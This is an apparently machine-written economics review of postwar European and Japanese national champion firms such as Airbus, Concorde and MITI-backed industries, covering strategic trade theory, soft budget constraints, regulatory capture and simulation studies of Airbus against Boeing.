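# European and Japanese national champions, their capture risks, and what the record suggests for frontier AI labs

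## What a national champion is and how to judge one

A national champion is a firm that a government favours over its rivals so that the country will have a leading firm in that industry. From the 1950s on, governments in Western Europe and Japan backed such firms in aircraft, computers, cars and semiconductors with public money, public orders and protection from foreign competitors. Airbus, which began in 1970 as a Franco-German venture, now shares the world market for large airliners with Boeing. Concorde, the supersonic airliner that Britain and France built together, carried passengers for 27 years but never came close to paying for itself. The French computer maker Groupe Bull needed repeated rescues. Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) became known for steering the country's industrial rise, though economists still dispute that reputation. The question of how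 such support turns out has returned with AI because the Trump administration plans to name more than two dozen American companies national champions, as Stan reported in *Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to be AI ‘national champions’* (2026).

### Which firms count

People use the term "national champion" loosely. In *A Policy for Industrial Champions*, a paper from the European Commission's enterprise department, Maincent and Navarro (2006) complained that no advocate of champions had defined the term clearly. It could refer to large companies, successful companies of any size, or companies in sectors that a country supposedly cannot do without. In *French Industrial Policy*, Guillou (2024) defines a champion as a multinational with its headquarters at home whose business also matters to national pride or sovereignty. Vinci, a construction group, and Unibail, a property company, are among the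 largest French multinationals by market value, but hardly anyone would call either a champion. In an essay on American experience, Baer instead defines a champion by the state's role, as a large corporation that receives public support in the hope that it will compete better abroad.

A definition by favour and motive is closer to Baer's than to Guillou's. It is also more practical, because counting only firms with international reach would exclude most of the failures from the record.

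Ownership is a poor guide to whether a company is a national champion. Guillou counts 85 companies in which the French state is the majority shareholder, and the state's presence is strong in former public monopolies that run networks and public services. But it owns only about 11% of Airbus. Pan American World Airways was a champion with no state shareholding and, for the most part, no direct subsidy. Baer recounts that the US government favoured the airline with good routes, mail contracts, military transport agreements and limits on foreign carriers.

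A regulated monopoly is also different from a national champion. AT&T ran most of the American telephone system for much of the twentieth century under public regulation, which was justified as a way to provide universal service at home rather than to compete with foreign rivals. Some large firms are neither monopolies of this kind nor champions. General Motors, Ford and Chrysler came to dominate the American car market after the Second World War with only modest government involvement, according to Baer. But a firm's status can change over time, and these three moved some way towards being champions in 1981, when the government negotiated a limit on Japanese car exports to protect them.

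Industrial policy, the wider category, is government action meant to change which industries or firms grow. Juhász, Lane and Rodrik (2023), in *The New Economics of Industrial Policy*, stress that officials choose to promote one activity and not another, though they usually don't name the activity they passed over. A grant open to every battery maker in the country is industrial policy, but it doesn't create a national champion. The OECD's *Roundtable on Competition Policy, Industrial Policy and National Champions* (2009) made the same distinction. This distinction matters because nearly every country practises some kind of industrial policy, as Terzi, Singh and Sherwood (2022) found in *Industrial Policy for the 21st Century*, which reviewed cases including the United States. Picking out single firms is harder to defend. Falck, Gollier and Woessmann (2011) collected economists' models that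 took several approaches to the subject in *Industrial Policy for National Champions*, and concluded that a general case is difficult to make on purely economic grounds. They thought politics explained such policies better.

### How governments favour a firm

Eight instruments recur in the cases, usually several at a time.

- Equity: the state buys shares in the firm or keeps those it already has. France owns about a quarter of the defence company Thales.
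- Loans: the state lends below market rates or guarantees a bank's loan. Launch aid for aircraft is a variant in which the firm repays from sales, and repays less, or nothing, if sales fall short.
- Research grants, which pay part of the cost of developing a product.
- Reserved public orders: ministries and public agencies buy from the champion, sometimes above the market price. Terzi and colleagues name IBM, Boeing and Lockheed among American champions that have received government contracts.
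- Import protection, through tariffs, quotas or control over the foreign currency that importers need.
- Arranged mergers: the government presses domestic rivals to combine, or waves through a merger that competition law would normally stop. Blocking a foreign takeover serves the same purpose.
- Diplomatic selling: ministers and embassies lobby foreign buyers, and a public export bank finances the purchase.
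- Lenient regulation, such as an exemption from antitrust law or lighter oversight.

Some of these forms of support are much easier to see than others. A research grant appears in a budget, but an inflated price on a reserved order is hidden in the buying ministry's accounts. Import protection costs the treasury nothing, because customers pay for it through higher prices. Counts of subsidies therefore tend to understate what a champion received.

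### Capture and political direction

When a state and a firm depend on each other for a long time, either can gain improper influence over the other. Capture means a public body comes to serve the firm it funds or oversees instead of the public. Under political direction, politicians use the favoured firm for their own ends, such as creating jobs in marginal districts.

The protection Pan Am received is a plausible case of capture. American regulators controlled fares and allocated routes, and for decades Pan Am and its fellow flag carrier TWA dominated air travel to and from the country. Deregulation in 1978 exposed how poorly adapted the two airlines were to competition, and Pan Am collapsed in 1991. Baer's account establishes the protection and its effect on the airlines, but not that the regulators were acting for the airlines' sake. Capture is usually hard to prove because a regulator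 who honestly believes that a strong flag carrier serves the public will often make the same decisions as a captured one. Evidence about motive has to come from correspondence, careers or an inquiry.

Political direction tends to be easier to detect. In *National and European Champions*, Seabright cited the quarrel between France and Germany over the nationality of Airbus's chief executive. Running an airliner company doesn't require a particular nationality, and Seabright took the quarrel as a bad sign for the company's governance.

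### The postwar setting

France went furthest in Europe. The French technology blog Opinions Libres (2016) dates the era of large state industrial projects, which the French remember as Gaullist, from the Fourth Republic (1946 to 1958) to the end of François Mitterrand's first term in the 1980s. *The Industrial Champion* (2016) traces the deliberate strategy of backing one leading firm per industry to the presidency of Georges Pompidou (1969 to 1974), when the administration set out to prepare French companies for international competition and to turn a leading firm into a global player with full state support. In 1984 the government let the engineering and steel group Creusot-Loire go bankrupt, though it had more than 30,000 employees. BSI Economics' *Industrial policy in France (2/2)* treats the refusal to rescue it as a fundamental break with the policy of supporting champions.

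Britain relied heavily on mergers. The Labour government of the 1960s set up the Industrial Reorganisation Corporation, which encouraged domestic rivals in cars and electrical engineering to combine into firms large enough to compete abroad. One of these firms, British Leyland, needed a state takeover in 1975.

West German governments professed more faith in competition but did not always act on it. They paid for computer and aircraft development from the 1960s, and German law lets the economics minister overrule the cartel office on a merger. A minister used this power to let the energy company E.ON buy the gas supplier Ruhrgas. Maincent and Navarro count this among the cases in which the wish for a champion played some part. Even so, they quote Mario Monti, a former European competition commissioner, who thought the French approached the subject with a vigour and system that the Germans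 lacked.

Japan's arrangements were different, as Okazaki describes in *Industrial Policy in Japan*. After wartime price controls and rationing ended in 1949, the year MITI was founded, the government built new policy tools. Two public banks, the Export Bank of Japan (1950) and the Japan Development Bank (1951), lent at low interest, largely from households' postal savings. A 1952 law provided for research subsidies and cut corporate tax for firms that installed approved equipment.

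The government's strongest tool in the 1950s was its control of foreign currency. All foreign currency went to the government, which drew up a budget for its use, and MITI wrote the part that covered imports of goods. For a controlled class of goods, which took 70 to 80% of the budget, MITI fixed an amount for each commodity and divided it among firms. These allotments acted as import quotas, and the firms that received them could profit because imports were scarce. MITI tied the allotments to exports and investment in equipment, so a company that did what the ministry wanted got more. Steelmakers, for example, received both Development Bank loans and the currency to import modern rolling mills. The system lasted until the early 1960s, when Japan opened its trade on the advice of the International Monetary Fund and the United States, among others. Loans, tax relief and research subsidies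 continued after that.

Okazaki uses the term "targeting" for Japanese policies that directed loans, subsidies, tax relief or protection to industries the government considered strategic. A targeted industry could contain several competing Japanese firms, so it fits the idea of a national champion less closely than a French company that faced no competition at home.

The Treaty of Rome of 1957 prohibited, in principle, public support that distorted competition between member states, but the European Commission did not enforce the rule vigorously until the 1980s. Guillou sets out four tests for what EU law calls state aid: the measure benefits businesses or particular lines of production, the money comes from a public authority, the measure is selective, and it affects competition. A general cut in company tax is not state aid because it is not selective. To decide whether a government has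 distorted competition, officials ask whether a private investor would have put in money on the same terms.

Maincent and Navarro found that by the early 1990s, European policy had moved from supporting chosen sectors towards measures open to all firms. This shift later reversed. Governments rescued banks and then carmakers after the 2008 financial crisis, and the Commission relaxed its state aid rules for the pandemic in 2020 and the energy crisis in 2022. EU members declared 334 billion euros of aid for 2021.

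### Five yardsticks

Arguments about champions often go nowhere because the two sides mean different things by success. There are at least five things they could mean.

1. Technical success: the product does what its designers set out to make it do.
2. Commercial survival: the firm stays in business by selling to customers who could buy elsewhere, without fresh rescues.
3. Return to the taxpayer: the public money comes back with interest. If the state pays out $S_t$ in year $t$ and receives $R_t$ in repayments, royalties, dividends or share sales, the test is whether $\sum_t (R_t - S_t)/(1+r)^t$ is at least zero, where $r$ is the return the money could have earned in another use of similar risk.
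4. National welfare: the country's residents, counted together as taxpayers, shareholders, workers and customers, end up better off than they would have been without the support.
5. World welfare: the same sum, taken over everybody, foreign competitors and their customers included.

An invented case shows how much the results of these tests can differ. A government spends 10 billion euros on an aircraft maker and gets 7 billion back, both in present value, so taxpayers lose 3 billion. The aircraft flies well and sells. The firm's shareholders, all of them at home, gain 6 billion in profit that would otherwise have gone to a foreign manufacturer, and airlines at home and abroad each save 1 billion because competition has lowered prices. The country gains 4 billion overall (6 plus 1 minus 3). Foreigners lose 5 billion, since their manufacturer loses 6 and their airlines save 1, so the world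 is 1 billion worse off. The firm passes the tests of technology, survival and national welfare but fails those of taxpayer return and world welfare, so a politician and a finance ministry could disagree about whether it succeeded without either getting a fact wrong.

Real cases can also pass one test and fail another. Concorde worked technically but failed commercially, which Seabright blames partly on engineers driving the project with too little thought for customers. Using a simulation, Seabright and Damien Neven estimated that Europe's public investment in Airbus was likely to earn a comfortable return, mostly at Boeing's expense. Seabright concluded that such a subsidy war may make sense for Europe and still be self-defeating for the world.

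National welfare is the yardstick people most often replace with an easier one. Juhász and colleagues distinguish effectiveness from success. A policy is effective if it moves the quantity it aimed at, such as investment or exports. To succeed, it must also correct a real market failure without causing too much damage elsewhere. A policy that raises investment in steel when the market was failing in pharmaceuticals is effective but wastes the money.

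### What would have happened anyway

The last two yardsticks require comparing what happened with what would have happened if the government had not acted. Nobody can observe this counterfactual, and much of the disagreement about champions is about what it would have looked like.

Okazaki describes a small, clear example from before MITI existed. In January 1947, the Japanese government began to concentrate materials and credit on coal and steel. Coal output rose, but it had been rising before the policy started, so the increase alone doesn't show that the policy worked. Steel is better evidence because its output began to climb only in early 1947. Textile output fell that year as resources went elsewhere, and an assessment of only the favoured industries would have missed that loss.

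Comparing many industries does not remove the difficulty, because governments do not choose industries at random. If supported industries grow more slowly than the rest, officials may have given money to well-connected laggards. They may equally have helped industries that a market failure was holding back and that would have grown even more slowly without support. Juhász and colleagues argue that simple correlations are not enough to distinguish a government that serves lobbyists from one that promotes development.

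Researchers can do better by comparing changes over time. Okazaki reports such a study of a 1983 Japanese law that helped depressed industries shed excess capacity. The study followed 120 industries from 1980 to 1986, 26 of which came under the law. Return on assets in those 26 rose by about 3.4 percentage points relative to the others, and productivity growth improved too. These gains can be credited to the law only if both groups would otherwise have changed in parallel. That is a strong assumption, since MITI designated industries because they were in trouble, and some troubled industries recover without help.

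A single firm has no such comparison group, and any estimate of what would have happened without it has to include how rivals and regulators would have reacted. Seabright thinks that if Airbus had never existed, the American authorities would probably not have let Boeing take over McDonnell Douglas, its last large domestic competitor. There might then still have been two makers of large airliners.

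Each kind of evidence deals with this problem differently. Economic theory sets out the conditions under which support could benefit a country, and simulations quantify them by using assumptions about costs and demand to model what would have happened without it. Legal findings, above all those of the World Trade Organization on Airbus, address whether subsidies harmed a competitor. Archives and audits record what ministers knew and spent, while company histories follow a firm through its rescues and changes of strategy. Statistical studies compare many industries at once, so they suit Japan better than France. Official inquiries can compel testimony about how overseers and firms dealt with each other, so they are the best source on capture but a weak one on whether the country gained.

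## Theory of when support can pay and why it lasts

Economists long objected to export subsidies because, in a competitive industry, the money ends up with foreign customers as lower prices. In the early 1980s Barbara Spencer and James Brander worked out an exception for industries with room for only a few firms. These firms can earn more than their capital would earn elsewhere, and a government may be able to move that extra profit from a foreign firm to a domestic one. Economists call this strategic trade policy. *Strategic Trade Policy* (Brander 1995) explains that "strategic" refers to firms whose profits depend directly on each other's decisions, not to defence.

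### Moving profit from a rival

*Is Free Trade Passé?* (Krugman, 1987) sets out the argument in a small payoff table. Boeing and Airbus each decide whether to build a 150-seat airliner. All the aircraft are sold to third countries, so each side's national gain is its firm's profit. If both firms build, each loses 5, but a firm that builds alone earns 100.

| | Airbus builds | Airbus stays out |
| --- | --- | --- |
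| Boeing builds | Boeing −5, Airbus −5 | Boeing 100, Airbus 0 |
| Boeing stays out | Boeing 0, Airbus 100 | Boeing 0, Airbus 0 |

Boeing has a head start and commits itself first. Airbus would then lose 5 by entering, so it stays out.

Now suppose Europe promises, before Boeing has committed, to pay Airbus 10 if it builds. Airbus then earns 5 if Boeing builds too and 110 if it doesn't, so it will build either way. Boeing can work this out, so it stays out to avoid losing 5. Airbus ends up with 110, of which 10 came from European taxpayers. Europe as a whole is 100 better off and the United States is 100 worse off, but European taxpayers are still down 10 unless the state takes a share of the profit.

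The gain is smaller if Airbus might have won the market anyway. With an even chance of that, Europe's expected gain is 50.

The result also depends on Boeing's costs. In Macmillan's *High-Technology Export Subsidies*, a textbook chapter, Boeing is the more efficient firm and makes 5 even when it shares the market. With the same European subsidy of 10, the table becomes:

| | Airbus builds | Airbus stays out |
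| --- | --- | --- |
| Boeing builds | Boeing 5, Airbus 5 | Boeing 125, Airbus 0 |
| Boeing stays out | Boeing 0, Airbus 110 | Boeing 0, Airbus 0 |

Airbus enters, but Boeing no longer has a reason to leave. Airbus receives 10 and reports a profit of 5, so Europe loses 5. Europe still loses 5 with the textbook's subsidy of 25, because the subsidy only moves money from the treasury to Airbus. Europe loses whatever Airbus would have lost without help. *Controversies in Trade Policy*, a set of teaching slides (Bishop 2009), puts that figure at 20 instead of 5, so Europe loses 20. Airbus shows a profit in both versions, so no one can judge from a champion's accounts whether the policy worked.

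Bishop adds that Boeing may be the only one to know how good its technology is, in which case Europe would have to bet on whether Boeing will leave. If $q$ is the chance that it leaves, the bet pays on average when $100q > 5(1-q)$, or when $q$ is above about 5%. This threshold is low because the example's invented prize is 20 times as large as its invented loss, so it isn't strong evidence for subsidies. If the prize and the loss were equal, $q$ would have to be above 50%.

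### Subsidies when both firms stay

Real firms also decide how much to sell. Spencer and Brander (2008), in *strategic trade policy*, a dictionary entry on their own theory, set out a model in which both firms export to a third country and each chooses its output given the other's. Let $x$ and $y$ be the two outputs, $p(x+y)$ the price, $c$ the home firm's unit cost and $s$ the subsidy per unit. The home firm's profit is

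$$x\,p(x+y) - cx + sx$$

The subsidy works like a cut in costs. The home firm sells more, the price falls, and the foreign firm cuts back.

A simple example shows how much a subsidy can gain. Suppose Airbus and Boeing have the same unit cost, the price would be 12 above this cost if nobody sold anything, and each aircraft sold lowers the price by 1. Without subsidies, each firm sells 4 aircraft at a margin of 4 and earns 16. If Europe pays Airbus 3 per aircraft, which is the best rate in this example, Airbus sells 6 and Boeing 3, at a margin of 3 before the subsidy. Europe then earns 18 after deducting the subsidy, and Boeing earns 9. Europe's income therefore rises by only 2, to far less than the 100 in the entry table, because a gain that large is possible only when the subsidy keeps the rival out altogether.

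If the United States pays the same subsidy, each firm sells 5 aircraft at a margin of 2 and each country gets 10. With no subsidies, each would get 16. But each government does better by subsidising, whatever the other does. It gets 18 instead of 16 if the other doesn't subsidise, and 10 instead of 9 if the other does. Spencer and Brander's own figures follow the same pattern, with each country's gain falling from 25 to 10. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and they see it as a reason for trade agreements that bind both sides.

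In this example, airlines gain 18 from the lower prices that the subsidy contest brings, more than the 12 that the two countries lose between them. The gain is larger because, without subsidies, the two sellers would hold back output to keep prices up. The example leaves out the economies of scale that are lost when production is split between two aircraft makers. Seabright was more pessimistic about subsidy wars partly because of this loss.

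### The premises

The argument holds only if there are few firms and a barrier keeps others out. Krugman points out that if the market can support four or five makers, new entrants compete away the extra profit and the subsidy goes to foreign customers.

The government also has to know the rival's costs and how the rival will react, and Krugman doubted that economists had reliable models of such firms. He cites a result by Jonathan Eaton and Gene Grossman that if the two firms compete by setting prices instead of quantities, the best policy changes from an export subsidy to an export tax. A tax pushes up the home firm's price, the foreign firm responds by raising its own, and the home country gains from the softer competition.

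Officials also need to understand the rest of the economy, because a country can't give every industry an advantage over the others. A subsidised aircraft maker hires engineers whom other exporters wanted, which leaves those exporters weaker against their own foreign rivals.

Support can pay only if other governments don't retaliate, or don't retaliate enough to matter. Krugman's real example is European telecommunications equipment, where each country bought from its own suppliers, so no supplier could reach the scale that the whole European market would have allowed.

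Finally, the rival has to believe the government will keep its promise of support. In Brander's version of the game, once the foreign firm has backed off, the government would like to withdraw its support, because it is costly and no longer needed. A rival that foresees the withdrawal won't back off in the first place, so the government has to commit itself in a way that prevents it from withdrawing.

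Krugman concluded that the likely gains were too small to justify the political risks, and that free trade was still a sensible rule of thumb, although theory no longer showed it to be the best policy. He said most of the economists who built the new theory agreed. His judgement rests partly on a view of politics, so it is weaker for a government that can resist lobbying. It is also weaker for an industry where the potential gains are large.

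### Infant industries and learning by doing

The infant-industry argument is older, and it doesn't require anyone abroad to lose. A new firm has high costs because it lacks experience. Its costs fall as it produces, which economists call learning by doing, but it can't survive long enough to learn while established foreign firms undercut it. Aircraft fit this pattern well. Baldwin and Krugman describe how their average cost falls steeply as the total number built rises.

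For support to pay, an infant firm must eventually survive on its own, and its later gains must repay its early losses. Suppose a firm loses 100 a year for five years and then earns 50 a year above the normal return, indefinitely. At an interest rate of 7%, the losses are worth about 410 today and the gains about 509, so the support pays. At 10%, the losses are worth about 379 and the gains only about 310, so the support is a bad investment even though the firm still learns to survive on its own.

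Even when a project's benefits exceed its costs, private lenders may not fund it. One reason is that the firm can't keep what it learns to itself, because competitors take its products apart and copy them. Krugman thought such spillovers of knowledge were most likely where research is a large part of costs, but nobody could say whether a dollar of semiconductor research brought ten cents of outside benefit or ten dollars. To justify a national policy, the spillovers must also stay mostly within the country, which may happen when knowledge spreads through personal contact, as in Silicon Valley.

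Support can also pay by coordinating firms. *Industrial Policy in Japan: A Political Economy View* (Okuno-Fujiwara, 1991) describes industries that can settle either with nobody producing, because costs are too high at a small scale, or with everybody producing at low cost. An assembler and its parts makers may each be waiting for the other to start, and a government that gets them to move together lowers the true cost of production. Foreign customers can gain from this too. By contrast, a subsidy that only shifts profit lowers the firm's private cost but not the country's total cost, which includes the subsidy.

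Neither knowledge spillovers nor coordination problems are much of an argument for a single champion. Funding research across the industry deals with spillovers more directly, and several domestic firms can then use the results. To solve a coordination problem, the government has to get many firms to act at once. Learning by doing favours one firm only when a market is so small that splitting production would keep every firm's costs high.

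### Why a bad project keeps its funding

Both arguments are for temporary support. The profit-shifting subsidy is no longer needed once the rival leaves the market, and an infant industry should need no help once its firms have learned to compete. Support often continues anyway, and it can do so even when officials are competent and honest.

The central idea, the soft budget constraint, comes from the Hungarian economist János Kornai's work on socialist economies. A firm faces a hard constraint if it must cover its spending from its earnings. In Kornai (1986), *The Soft Budget Constraint*, the constraint softens as the firm becomes more confident that someone else, typically the state, will cover any shortfall, for example through subsidies, tax exemptions or easy credit. Because the constraint depends on the firm's expectations, a firm that has never been rescued can already have a soft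 budget, and it will respond less to prices and costs than a firm that fears bankruptcy.

A state may keep paying for a disappointing project because finishing it loses less money than stopping. Suppose a ministry has spent 10 on an aircraft that turns out worse than promised. Finishing it will cost another 6, and sales will then bring in 8. Nobody would have chosen to start a project that costs 16 and returns 8. But the 10 is already spent, so the ministry pays the remaining 6 and loses 8 overall instead of the 10 it would lose by stopping.

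Suppose a government has spent $F$ on a project, must pay another $k$ to finish it, and will then recover $R$. Finishing makes sense when $R > k$, but starting made sense only if $R > F + k$. If $R$ is between $k$ and $F + k$, the government should finish the project even though it shouldn't have started it.

Managers can predict before they apply whether a lender will keep funding a bad project. The model in *Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies* (Dewatripont and Maskin, 1995) rests on this foresight. Managers know from the start whether their project is good, but the lender finds out only after sinking the first instalment. A manager with a bad project gains reputation and perks if the lender funds it to completion, but loses out if the lender stops halfway. A credible threat to stop would therefore deter managers with bad projects from applying. A lender with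 plenty of money can't make that threat credible, because everyone knows that once the first instalment is spent, both sides will prefer to continue.

Splitting the loan among several lenders can restore the threat to cut off funding. The first lender runs out of funds and has to bring in a second, who can't see how carefully the first has supervised the project and wants a share of the proceeds. Since the first lender now keeps less of what good supervision earns, it supervises less, and the finished project is worth less. If its value in the example falls from 8 to 5, nobody will pay the last 6. Borrowers with bad projects then don't apply, and the lenders avoid the loss of 8.

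A government is badly placed to copy this, since it can nearly always find the money. Caring about public welfare makes it even harder for a government to stop. Suppose continuing a project costs 6 and would bring in only 5 from sales, but the ministry values the jobs saved at 3. A bank would stop, while the ministry would continue because it counts a return of 8. Similarly, in Dewatripont and Maskin's model, a lender that cares about everyone's welfare refinances more readily than one that cares about profit. Maskin (1996) thought the decentralised economies of the West were much less prone to the problem than Eastern Europe had been, though not immune. But a Western champion backed by one patient state is in much the same position as the firms Kornai studied.

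The official in the original example ignores the 10 already spent and continues because 8 is more than 6. People often call such decisions examples of the sunk-cost fallacy, but someone who commits that fallacy treats the 10 as a reason to go on. If sales would bring in only 4, paying another 6 would add 2 to the loss, and an official who paid it to avoid "wasting" the 10 would be making a mistake. To an outsider, both officials are spending more on a losing project. Only the forecasts they had at the time can distinguish them, which is one reason the papers on Britain's failed attempt to cancel Concorde matter.

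If the 6 runs out and the firm reports that another 6 will bring in the same 8, paying again is sensible on that forecast, even though the total loss has grown from 8 to 14. Each rescue in a series can look right when it is made, as long as someone keeps supplying optimistic forecasts.

### Capture in theory

George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) is the best-known statement of the economic theory of capture. Industries want favours from the state, and a small group with a lot at stake organises more easily than a large group whose members each have little at stake. For example, a subsidy might give a firm €100 million a year and cost 50 million taxpayers €2.40 each, a total of €120 million. The country would lose €20 million a year. The firm would rationally spend a large part of its €100 million to keep the subsidy, but hardly any taxpayer would spend an afternoon opposing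 it to save €2.40. Krugman expected the same problem with strategic trade policy and cited American protection for sugar and lumber as a warning.

Okuno-Fujiwara similarly describes Japanese policy as the outcome of bargaining among insiders, usually producers, with consumers left out. That fits Stigler's argument but, as with Pan Am's regulators, doesn't establish what motivated the officials.

Every large firm has a concentrated interest in public money, so this argument alone cannot explain why governments refuse some of them, as France refused Creusot-Loire in 1984. Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole added a reason why some public bodies are easier to capture than others. In their 1991 work on regulatory capture, the firm knows its own costs, but the agency that oversees it only sometimes discovers them. In the aircraft example, the firm says it needs 6 to finish when it needs 4. An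 official who discovers this can report it or keep quiet. Silence is worth 2 to the firm, so it can offer the official something in return, such as a later job. The more money the firm can make from hidden information, the greater the risk of capture. One remedy is to pay the firm closer to its audited costs, which leaves it less to gain from hiding information but also gives it less reason to cut those costs.

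This dependence can do harm even when the agency isn't captured, because an honest official who has only the firm's forecast will also approve the 6.

### Choosing projects and ending them

In 2005 Seabright explained these failures by arguing that markets are much better than politicians at ending projects that fail. He saw no evidence that politicians choose worse projects than private markets do, so his view differs from the usual complaint about governments "picking winners".

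Seabright's claim about choosing is the weaker one. It rests on some spectacular private mistakes, such as Enron and WorldCom, and on a lack of rigorous evidence in either direction, which doesn't establish that there is no difference between public and private choices. Seabright himself lists biases that should make public choices worse. Politicians like projects that are large, visible and sheltered from competition, and they favour high technology whether or not it suits the place. He cites work by Karen-Helene Midelfart-Knarvik and Henry Overman, who found that European state and regional aid often failed to attract the industries it was meant for because it was given without regard to factors such as the local supply of skilled workers.

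State support also depends on which firms get considered. Anyone can come up with a private project, but established firms tend to reach the minister first. Bart Hobijn and Boyan Jovanovic, whom Seabright also cites, found that new firms drove almost all of the American stock market's recovery in the 1980s and 1990s. Officials could therefore judge the proposals they receive as well as any banker and still choose worse projects, because they never see the best one.

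The claim about ending projects has more evidence behind it. Richard Disney, Jonathan Haskel and Ylva Heden studied British manufacturing from 1980 to 1992. As Seabright reports, half the growth in output per worker came from better plants replacing worse ones, as did 80 to 90% of the growth in total factor productivity (output per unit of all inputs together). Much of this happened inside companies that owned several plants and closed the bad ones, but only where they faced real competition. In an older example, of 300 independent American car manufacturers in 1900, 297 did not last long into the century. A government that had chosen one of them at random to support would almost certainly have chosen a firm that would soon have failed without help.

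These findings show that closure matters for growth, but not that politicians close failing projects less often than private sponsors do. For that claim, Seabright relies on the pressure of voters and lobbies, and Dewatripont and Maskin's model adds an economic reason. The claim is plausible and well supported by theory, but Seabright's essay doesn't measure it. A direct test would compare how long failing projects of similar size last under public and private sponsors.

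Seabright also concedes that a refusal to give up can be a strength, because private investors sometimes leave too early and a new aircraft maker may need a backer who won't. He even suggests that open-ended funding may lead to success in aerospace, for technical reasons that few other industries share. Dewatripont and Maskin model the same trade-off. Small, scattered lenders stop bad projects, but they also fail to fund excellent ones that take a long time to pay off, and an economy with large lenders can end up richer despite the failures it finances.

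The payoff tables show why persistence could work for Airbus. Boeing stays out only if it believes Europe will keep paying while both firms lose money. A government known to be unable to end its support would easily convince Boeing of this, while one known for cutting its losses couldn't. But if Boeing is the more efficient firm, it never leaves, and the same inability commits Europe to paying year after year. A champion that feels safe may also let its costs rise, which gives its rival more reason to stay.

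A time limit on support would cap the loss. Okuno-Fujiwara recommends an explicit and credible limit when governments protect declining industries, since firms otherwise have little reason to leave. A fixed end date is more of a problem when the support is for a new entrant, because a rival with enough cash can wait until the support ends.

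## Simulation models of Airbus and its rivals

The payoff tables use invented numbers to show how a subsidy to Airbus could pay. Simulations of the aircraft market instead use numbers based on actual costs, prices and sales. Baldwin and Krugman (1988), in *Industrial Policy and International Competition in Wide-Bodied Jet Aircraft*, modelled the first Airbus, the A300, and found that Europe roughly broke even on it. Neven and Seabright's 1995 simulation covered public investment in Airbus as a whole and found a more favourable result for Europe. Irwin and Pavcnik (2001), in *Airbus versus Boeing Revisited*, studied a subsidy agreement and the likely sales of the A380, Airbus's double-deck airliner.

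### How a calibrated model works

The modeller starts by assuming how costs fall with experience, how many aircraft airlines buy at each price, and how the manufacturers compete. Baldwin and Krugman wrote the production cost of the next aircraft as

$$c = hK^{-g}$$

where $K$ is the number the firm has already built, $h$ sets the level of costs and $g$ the speed of learning. They took $g$ to be 0.2, an industry estimate, which means that the cost falls by about 13% each time the total built doubles. For demand, they assumed that a 1% rise in price cuts sales by $E$ percent, with $E = 2$ as the central case. For competition, they assumed that each firm chooses its output given the other's.

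The price then follows from

$$p = \frac{m}{1 - s/E}$$

where $s$ is a firm's share of sales and $m$ is its cost for one more aircraft, less what the extra experience will save it later. With $E = 2$, the price is 1.5 times Boeing's $m$ if Boeing has two-thirds of the market, and twice $m$ if it has the whole market. Taking Airbus away therefore raises the price by a third, as long as Boeing's costs stay the same.

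Calibration means choosing a model's remaining numbers so that it reproduces observed facts. Baldwin and Krugman calibrated their model to 1984, when airlines took 48 aircraft of this type at about $50 million each and Airbus had 39.6% of the sales. They then removed Airbus, solved the model again and compared the two results. Data on later sales can test only the result with Airbus.

### The A300 against the Boeing 767

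Baldwin and Krugman chose the Airbus A300 and the Boeing 767 because airlines could use either on the same routes. The A300 had few sales until 1979 and no close competitor until Boeing delivered the first 767 in 1982. The subsidy to Airbus hadn't kept Boeing out, so any gain to Europe had to come from something other than an Airbus monopoly.

They put development costs at $1.5 billion for each firm. To match the 1984 figures, they had to set Airbus's production costs 17.2% higher than Boeing's for the same number of aircraft. They treated launch aid as a shareholding by investors who would accept a low return. Even investors who wanted no return would have lost money on the A300.

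In the model, Airbus sells 398 aircraft by 1998 and Boeing 573, mostly at around $50 million. Without Airbus, airlines wait for the 767, and Boeing sells 542 at $63 million to $70 million. The table shows the effects of Airbus's presence by region and in total, in billions of 1974 dollars at an interest rate of 5%.

| | Gain to customers | Cost to taxpayers or Boeing | Net |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
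| Europe | 1.43 | 1.47 | −0.04 |
| United States | 2.30 | 5.28 | −2.98 |
| Rest of the world | 1.81 | 0 | 1.81 |
| World | 5.54 | 6.75 | −1.21 |

Europe's gain comes from cheaper aircraft for its own airlines, a benefit the payoff tables leave out. Europe gains about $0.5 billion at a 3% interest rate but loses almost $0.9 billion at 10%.

Baldwin and Krugman also ran a version in which airlines that couldn't buy a wide-bodied jet in 1979 to 1981 never made up for it later. In that version, Europe gains about a billion. For the United States, they report a loss of half a billion in the text, but the figures in their table imply a gain of about 0.8 billion. They considered the version in which airlines wait more realistic. That seems right, since an airline that can't get an aircraft this year usually still needs one three years later.

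The weakest number in the model is $E$, which measures how sensitive airlines are to the price of this kind of aircraft. Nobody had estimated it, so Baldwin and Krugman derived it from passenger demand. They estimated that a 1% rise in fares cuts air travel by 2.85%. If aircraft make up a fifth of the cost of a flight, a 1% rise in aircraft prices cuts demand for aircraft by 0.57%. They then added a guess of between 1 and 2 to account for airlines that switch to a larger or smaller type. With $E$ at 1.57, the subsidy costs $0.3 billion and European customers gain nearly $2 billion. With $E$ at 2.5, the subsidy costs about $2 billion and those customers gain about $1 billion. Europe's result therefore changes from a clear gain to a clear loss depending on a value that is partly a guess. In the waiting version, the United States loses at every value they tried.

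Two economists published comments alongside the paper. Richard Harris objected that Baldwin and Krugman inferred the subsidy from the low return that would make Airbus's entry look worthwhile, instead of measuring it. An error in the model's costs or demand therefore becomes an error in the estimated subsidy. Catherine Mann pointed out that a manufacturer also learns from one generation of aircraft to the next. If building the A300 taught Airbus how to build later aircraft, counting the whole cost against the A300 alone makes the policy look worse than it was.

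### Why customers gained little in the 1995 study

Neven and Seabright found a more favourable result for Europe but only modest gains for customers. In 2005, Seabright explained that lost economies of scale and the decline of McDonnell Douglas had offset the benefits of competition.

On Baldwin and Krugman's learning curve, a firm that has built half as many aircraft pays about 15% more to build the next one. Competition from Airbus didn't raise Boeing's costs this way in their model, because Boeing built slightly more 767s than it would have without a competitor. Without Airbus, Boeing would have held back output to keep prices up.

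The effect of McDonnell Douglas depends on what would have happened to it without Airbus. The earlier example of two exporters illustrates how much this matters. The price starts 12 above cost and falls by 1 with each aircraft sold. A single seller earns 36 and leaves airlines with a benefit of 18, while two equal sellers earn 16 each and leave airlines with a benefit of 32.

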